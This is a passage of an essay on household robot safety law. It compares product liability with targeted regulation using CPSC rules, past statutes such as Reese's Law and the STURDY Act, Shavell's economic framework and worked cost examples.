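Many writers think the main obstacle is how these robots work. AI Frontiers' *The Robot in Your Living Room Has No Rulebook* argues that product liability law assumes that products are predictable and that humans clearly oversee them, and that neither assumption holds for AI. Oxford Martin School's *AI robots can go rogue* notes that existing laws are untested on such robots, and asks whether the user, the manufacturer or the model's developer should take the blame.

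Maja Nisevic and Hangli Ge (2026) make a related argument in *When a Robot Kicks a Child*, a post on a blog of the Belgian university KU Leuven. They discuss the humanoid that kicked a boy at a show in China, and worry that a fault in one part of a robot can spread through parts made by other companies, which makes it harder to say who was responsible. They would rather start with prevention, and ask whether the robot could perceive the child properly, whether its safety limits were right and whether anyone was really in control.

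Those questions are useful to a regulator, and a lawyer would also ask them in a design defect case. Answering them does not require explaining what happened inside the neural network, just as courts have never required claimants to explain the chemistry of an exploding bottle. The boy's family could argue that a robot should not perform kicks when somebody is within reach, whatever software it uses. In the scald case, too, the child has to show that the robot was not safe enough and that this caused the burn.

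Bertolini (2016), in *Robots as Products*, objects to general claims about robots because the word covers very different machines. That caution applies here because a robot vacuum with a learned map raises almost none of these problems, and a humanoid with a fixed limit on what it may carry raises fewer than one without such a limit.

Fleet-wide records can also replace an explanation of one robot's behaviour. Suppose the manufacturer's robots dropped 2 pans in every 100,000 they carried before the update and 30 afterwards. Only about 2 of those 30 drops would have happened without the update, so the chance that the update caused any particular drop is roughly 93% (28 ÷ 30). A civil claimant in the US only has to show that something is more likely than not, so the records would be strong evidence even if no engineer could say why the new grip fails.

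But the sceptics are right about smaller increases in risk. If the update had raised the rate from 2 drops to 3 per 100,000 pans, the chance that it caused a particular drop would be only one in three. The child would lose on that evidence alone, even though the update had made every robot more dangerous. Over 10 million pans, the update would cause 100 extra drops, and perhaps none of the people burned could prove that it caused theirs. They could still argue that the robot should never have carried hot water.

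Defects are even harder to prove in robots that learn separately in each home, because there is no fleet of identical machines to compare. But software, unlike a broken bottle, can be tested again after the accident. An expert can load a copy of the robot's model into a simulation of the kitchen and run the same chore 10,000 times. If the simulated robot drops the pan in 400 of those runs, the jury doesn't need to know why. The test works only if the simulation is realistic and the company saved the exact version that was running at the time of the accident. If the robot overwrites its old model every night, the expert would have nothing to test.

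## Why targeted rules are rare and when they do better than liability

If missing logs and expensive experts defeat many good claims, robot makers have less reason to be careful than the law intends. A rule that applies before sale avoids this problem because it works even if nobody wins a case. The United States has such rules for well over a hundred kinds of household product and substance.

### The products that have their own rules

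CPSC's *Regulations, Mandatory Standards and Bans* has about 165 entries. About a third cover children's products, such as cribs, strollers and rattles. Roughly two-fifths cover chemicals, fuels and medicines, many of which must come in packaging that young children cannot open. The rest cover products such as mattresses, matchbooks and fireworks. Chainsaws, table saws, vacuum cleaners and robots are not on the list.

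The count is rough, because the entry for children's toys covers a whole industry while the rules for cribs fill several entries. The list also leaves out refrigerator doors, which appear in CPSC's *Rules Requiring a General Certificate of Conformity (GCC)*, which lists 39 rules for general-use products. CPSC's *Rules Requiring Third-Party Testing and a Children's Product Certificate* lists 54, and some rules appear in both. By any count, most of the thousands of types of product that CPSC (2022) says it regulates have no safety rule of their own.

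Many of the rules deal with hazards that a buyer would not notice, such as small magnets that, if swallowed, can pinch a child's intestines together. Household humanoids have hidden hazards too, such as falling when the battery fails.

Only about five entries cover powered machines that adults use: all-terrain vehicles, garage door openers, hair dryers, walk-behind mowers and portable generators. The garage door opener is most like a home robot, because it moves something heavy without anyone holding it.

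A company that sells a regulated product must certify that the product complies. For children's products, a CPSC-accepted laboratory must do the testing, but makers of general-use products may do their own. A humanoid for the whole family would probably count as general-use, so a mandatory standard would not automatically require independent testing. Congress or the CPSC would have to require it separately.

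### Deaths, a campaign and a statute

Congress ordered many of these rules itself. The CPSC's published version of the Consumer Product Safety Act has separate provisions on lawn darts, garage door openers, bicycle helmets, nursery products and toys. Congress usually acted after children had died, and often after their parents had campaigned for a law.

| Statute | Hazard | Deaths | Main requirement |
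|---|---|---|---|
| Refrigerator Safety Act, August 1956 | A child climbs in and cannot open the latch | 96 children between 1973 and 1984, years after the law | The door opens from inside |
| Garage door provision, 1990 | A closing door crushes a child | 46 children between 1982 and 1990 | The door reverses when it meets an obstacle |
| Reese's Law, August 2022 | A swallowed button battery burns the throat | 27 people between 2011 and 2021 | Young children cannot open the battery compartment |
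| STURDY Act, December 2022 | A dresser tips onto a child | Nearly 200 children between 2000 and 2022 | The dresser passes realistic stability tests |

The refrigerator rules took effect on 30 October 1958, according to a CPSC safety alert. They drew on an experiment that measured how hard small children push when shut in. BuzzFeed reports in a history of the law that three-year-olds pushed with an average force of 10 pounds and five-year-olds with 21. A regulator could set a limit on a robot's grip strength in the same way, by measuring how hard a small child can pull free.

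The law worked slowly because old refrigerators stayed in garages and backyards. In California, the rate at which children suffocated in refrigerators and freezers fell by about half between 1960 and 1981. Nationally, the CPSC knew of only two deaths in the 25 years before 2022. A rule for new humanoids would leave older ones just as dangerous, unless their makers could fix them with a software update.

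Reese Hamsmith, a toddler in Texas, died in December 2020 after swallowing a button battery from a remote control. Her mother, Trista Hamsmith, campaigned for a law, and Congress passed Reese's Law within two years. To implement it, the CPSC made an existing UL standard mandatory in 2023. The law covers nearly any consumer product with such a battery, so it already applies to the remote controls of some robot vacuums. Because the law targets a hazard, Congress did not have to define dozens of products.

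Families had won large sums over dressers that tipped over before Congress passed the STURDY Act. IKEA recalled 29 million chests and dressers in 2016 after several toddlers died. It paid $50 million to three families that year and $46 million to another in 2020. These payments gave IKEA a strong reason to change its designs, but a small importer that had never faced a claim could go on selling dressers that tipped over. The CPSC had been working on its own rule since 2017. The Act required it to mandate tests that account for carpet, loaded drawers and the weight of a climbing child, and allowed it to adopt an industry standard that included those tests. The CPSC adopted such a standard within months.

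The garage door rule is the best precedent for home robots. Makers had followed a voluntary standard since 1982, but CPSC's *36 Children Fatalities Parents Hold The Key To Garage Door Deaths* reported deaths in 21 states over seven years. It advised owners to check every month that the door reversed when it closed on a two-inch block of wood. Congress made the standard mandatory in 1990. Since 1993, new openers have also needed a second safeguard, such as a light beam across the doorway. Deaths fell from about five a year in the 1980s to a total of two in the decade before 2022.

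The CPSC chose these figures to celebrate its own anniversary, and a fall in deaths after a rule does not prove that the rule caused it. The agency mentions its 2010 rule when it reports that baby walker injuries fell by 88% between 1992 and 2020, but most of the fall came before that rule, after makers adopted a voluntary standard in 1997. The garage door figures are more convincing because the new safeguards act directly on the way children were dying, although owners were also replacing old openers throughout the period.

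Deaths do not always lead to a strict rule. Carbon monoxide from portable generators kills nearly 80 Americans a year, yet the CPSC's rule requires a warning label and does not limit how much of the gas generators emit. Generators are harder to make safe than refrigerator latches, and many of the victims are adults, which may have made a campaign harder to win. China is trying to write standards for humanoid robots before a comparable record of deaths exists.

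### Why most products have none

Legal hurdles are the best-supported explanation for why targeted rules are rare. In 2008, Congress told the CPSC to make voluntary standards for nursery products mandatory, and to strengthen them where that would further reduce the risk. The agency had to cover two product categories every six months, but it did not have to make the cost-benefit findings that most of its other rules have required since 1981. The CPSC now lists 28 sets of rules for these products, from bath seats to nursing pillows. During much of the same period, the agency worked on a rule for table saws without finishing it.

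Nursery products are easier to regulate than saws. Committees had already written many of the standards, and few companies want to publicly oppose safer cribs. Even so, the same agency wrote far more rules once Congress changed the procedure, so it evidently could have written more before.

Targeted rules are also rare because so many products are on sale. The CPSC had about 539 staff in 2022. Even at the pace Congress set for nursery products, the agency would need 250 years to write rules for 1,000 kinds of product. This explains why most products have no rule, but not why the CPSC has not written one for a particular product.

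Robots barely appear in injury statistics, which is a good explanation for why few targeted rules cover them. The same explanation cannot apply to chainsaws, which send thousands of people to hospital every year.

Manufacturers often prefer their own standards and have helped defeat mandatory ones, as table saw makers did. But they sometimes support a mandatory rule. The main American furniture trade group supported the final version of the STURDY Act, which applied to low-priced competitors as well as the group's own members.

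Fast design change is the weakest explanation for why targeted rules are rare, because ladders and kitchen knives have changed little in decades and have no CPSC rule either. Fast change is a better reason to write a rule carefully than to have none. The garage door rule has lasted for more than thirty years, partly because it tests whether the door reverses rather than how the motor works.

### Shavell's four factors

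Steven Shavell, an economist at Harvard Law School, gave the best-known account of when a rule does better than liability. Shavell (1984), in *Liability for Harm versus Regulation of Safety*, compared the two on four points:

- who knows more about the risk, the company or the regulator;
- whether the company could pay for all the harm it might cause;
- whether it would face a claim for that harm; and
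- how much each system costs to run.

Knowledge and administrative costs usually favour liability. A company tends to know its own product better than an official does, and courts deal only with accidents, while inspectors must also check products that never hurt anyone. The chance that a company will escape a claim or be unable to pay it favours regulation, because the company then has less reason to be careful. Shavell concludes that liability should mainly control the ordinary accidents that people already sue over, and that direct rules should play a large part where the hazard to health or the environment is serious. For example, a factory's smoke may make thousands of people ill, and none of them may be able to prove where it came from.

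When victims don't claim for all their injuries, a maker can save money by leaving out a worthwhile precaution. For example, if a humanoid robot causes an average of $100 of harm a year and a precaution costing $60 a year would prevent all of it, taking the precaution saves society $40 a year per robot. But if victims win compensation for only 40% of the harm, the maker expects to pay them $40. It saves $20 by leaving the precaution out, and the injuries continue. The maker would take the precaution only if victims recovered more than 60% of their losses.

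A court could correct this by awarding 2.5 times the harm, because 40% of $250 is $100. American juries sometimes award punitive damages to punish bad conduct, but they do not normally calculate how many other victims went unpaid.

A rule requiring the precaution would also solve the problem, provided the regulator knows which robots need it. The table adds a lighter and a heavier robot, for which the precaution also costs $60.

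| Robot | Expected harm a year | Maker expects to pay | Under liability | Under a rule for all three |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Light | $30 | $12 | Leaves it out, correctly | Wastes $30 |
| Medium | $100 | $40 | Leaves it out, losing society $40 | Takes it, correctly |
| Heavy | $200 | $80 | Takes it, correctly | Takes it, correctly |

The rule corrects liability's error on medium robots but introduces one on light robots, so it wastes more than it saves if light robots outsell medium ones by more than four to three. Robot vacuums outsell humanoids by thousands to one, so a rule that treated all home robots alike could easily do more harm than good. Exempting light robots would avoid most of the waste.

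In the mathematical model in Shavell's *A Model of the Socially Optimal Use of Liability and Regulation* (1983), regulation alone works poorly because officials do not know how much risk each company creates, and liability alone works poorly because some companies escape claims or cannot pay. Using both generally works better. The regulator can set a modest minimum standard, and the threat of a claim can lead the makers of the most dangerous machines to take more care than it requires.

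### A start-up with too little money

Suppose a start-up has sold 1,000 robots and has $3 million in assets. Each year there is a 1% chance that its batteries will cause a series of fires and do $10 million of damage. The expected harm is $100,000 a year, or again $100 a robot. But even if every victim sued and won, the company could lose only its $3 million. Its expected loss is therefore $30,000 a year, or $30 a robot, so it would leave out a $60 precaution that prevented the fires.

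Higher damages would make no difference, since the company has nothing more to lose. Strict liability may even work less well here than negligence. If a $20 precaution would halve the risk and a court would treat it as reasonable care, taking it would save the start-up only $15 a robot under strict liability, half of its expected loss, but the full $30 under negligence, because a careful company owes nothing.

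The start-up also has little reason to insure itself fully. Insuring the whole $10 million would cost at least $100,000 a year, mostly to protect victims whom the company could not have paid anyway. If the law made insurance compulsory and the insurer offered a large enough discount for safer batteries, the company would spend $60,000 on the precaution. If the insurer could not tell which batteries were safe, it would charge the same premium for all of them. Victims would get their money, but the robots would be no safer. In that case, a regulator that tests batteries could do better than compulsory insurance alone.

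### Whether liability makes products safer

These examples assume that companies respond to the threat of liability. In *The Uneasy Case for Product Liability*, Polinsky and Shavell (2010) doubted that companies respond enough to justify the cost of liability, at least for many widely sold products. Companies may already lose sales if their products hurt customers, and regulators may also require precautions. Polinsky and Shavell therefore counted only the additional safety that liability produces.

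They relied mainly on studies of three products. Makers of small aircraft spent $24 million on defending and paying claims in 1976 and $210 million in 1986. The rate of fatal accidents had been falling for years, but it fell more slowly as liability grew. A later study found that liability had made flying more dangerous, because higher prices kept people flying old planes. Something similar could happen with robot mowers if the cost of claims made them so expensive that people kept their riding mowers.

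The economist John Graham found no measurable effect of carmakers' liability on road deaths between 1950 and 1988. He also studied five safety problems in detail, including the Ford Pinto's fuel tank, and concluded that other pressures would eventually have produced every improvement. Lawsuits may have brought some of them sooner.

The third product was a childhood vaccine against diphtheria, tetanus and whooping cough. Claims against its makers rose from about two a year in the late 1970s to 217 a year in the mid-1980s, but the vaccine stayed the same. Its price rose twentyfold, and more than a million fewer preschool children received it.

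Polinsky and Shavell also estimated that the product liability system spends about a dollar on legal and administrative costs for every dollar a victim receives. Many victims already have health insurance, and their insurers may take back part of the award.

The law professors Goldberg and Zipursky (2010), in *The Easy Case for Products Liability Law*, replied that this evidence was far too thin. Vaccines and aircraft are unlike ordinary household goods, because aircraft makers must prevent crashes to sell planes and biology leaves vaccine makers few alternative designs. The studies also mostly compared product safety under strict liability with safety under negligence. None examined what would happen if injured customers could not sue at all.

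Goldberg and Zipursky cited interviews with executives of large companies, published in 1983 by George Eads and Peter Reuter. The executives said that liability influenced their designs more than regulation or concern for their reputation did, although it often gave them no clear idea of what to change. Lawsuits can also uncover hazards that journalists and regulators then take up, so pressure from regulation and reputation might weaken without lawsuits. Goldberg and Zipursky also thought Polinsky and Shavell trusted regulators such as the CPSC too much.

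On compensation, they gave the example of a man with $70,000 of uninsured losses who settles quickly for $60,000 and keeps $30,000 after his lawyer and insurer take their shares. The process is expensive and leaves him well short of his losses, but he may badly need the money. They also argued that people should be able to hold a company to account for wrongfully injuring them, whatever the effect on accident rates.

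In *A Skeptical Attitude About Product Liability Is Justified* (2010), Polinsky and Shavell pointed out that their critics had cited no study in which product liability reduced accidents, and had ignored its costs. They denied wanting to end liability for all widely sold products. The Cato Institute's *Does Product Liability Make Us Safer* (2012) similarly argued that liability should have a selective role because the market already encourages safety.

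Goldberg and Zipursky are more convincing about the evidence. Accident totals are too crude to detect a modest effect, and we can learn little about kitchen machines from three unusual products. But interviews with executives are also weak evidence, since a company can worry about lawsuits without making anything safer. The high legal costs are the sceptics' strongest point, especially for small injuries.

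The two sides disagree less about humanoids than they seem to. Polinsky and Shavell think liability is more useful for products that few people buy, because these get less attention from journalists and regulators. They also think the case for liability is stronger when the victim is not a customer, such as a visitor burned by someone else's robot. Household humanoids sell in tiny numbers and can hurt guests, so even these sceptics have good reason to keep liability for them. Their doubts apply better to robot vacuums, which millions of people buy after reading reviews. But reviewers can test how well a vacuum cleans far more easily than how well its maker protects the video it records.

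Legal costs and bad publicity could also lead the humanoid maker to take the $60 precaution. In one calculation, Polinsky and Shavell assume that a defendant's legal costs equal a third of the damages. That would raise the maker's expected cost from $40 to about $53 a robot-year, which is still less than $60. If accidents also cost it more than $7 a robot-year in lost sales, it would take the precaution without any rule. Whether it loses that much depends largely on whether buyers hear about the accidents.

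### Three machines compared

| | Chainsaw | Robot vacuum | Household humanoid |
|---|---|---|---|
| Who knows the risk | Makers, regulators and most users | Makers know most, but laboratories can test the main physical hazards | Makers know far more than regulators or owners |
| Whether the maker can pay | Usually | Usually, since most injuries are minor | Doubtful for a start-up |
| Whether victims will claim | Often after a serious injury | Rarely for a bruise or a leaked video | Probably after a serious injury, if the logs survive |
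| Cost of a rule | Moderate, with tests already available | Low for each machine, because makers sell millions | High for each machine while few are in use |
| Better approach | Liability and a voluntary standard | Liability for injuries, a rule for camera security | Liability with a few narrow rules |

Chainsaws need a targeted rule least. Their hazards are well known, their makers are mostly established companies, and victims know which machine cut them. That would change if makers stopped following the kickback standard, or if sellers whom nobody could sue began offering cheap saws.

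Whether liability or a targeted rule works better for a robot vacuum depends on the kind of harm. A battery fire leaves evidence, and a recall can remove the rest of the batch. If a stranger watches through the camera, the family may find no evidence of it, and product liability would mostly not cover the harm anyway. A binding security rule works better for that kind of harm, but it should also cover doorbells and baby monitors, which have the same weakness.

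The four factors conflict most for the humanoid. Its maker's greater knowledge favours liability, while the risk of bankruptcy and lost claims favours regulation. A rule that is expensive to run is also hard to justify while only a few hundred of the robots are in use.

A regulator could help sooner by making liability work better. Suppose it required humanoid makers to keep the records of any accident, at a cost of $5 a robot-year, and this raised the share of harm that victims recovered from 40% to 65%. The maker would then expect to pay $65 in damages without the precaution, so it would choose to take the $60 precaution. Society would still be $35 a robot-year better off, and the regulator would not need to know what the precaution was.

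The 65% is only an illustration, because nobody has measured how much more often victims would succeed with better records. Even with better records, victims could not collect from a bankrupt company. For a start-up, the regulator might have to combine record-keeping with compulsory insurance, or require the few precautions it can already test, such as having the robot sit down before its battery runs out.
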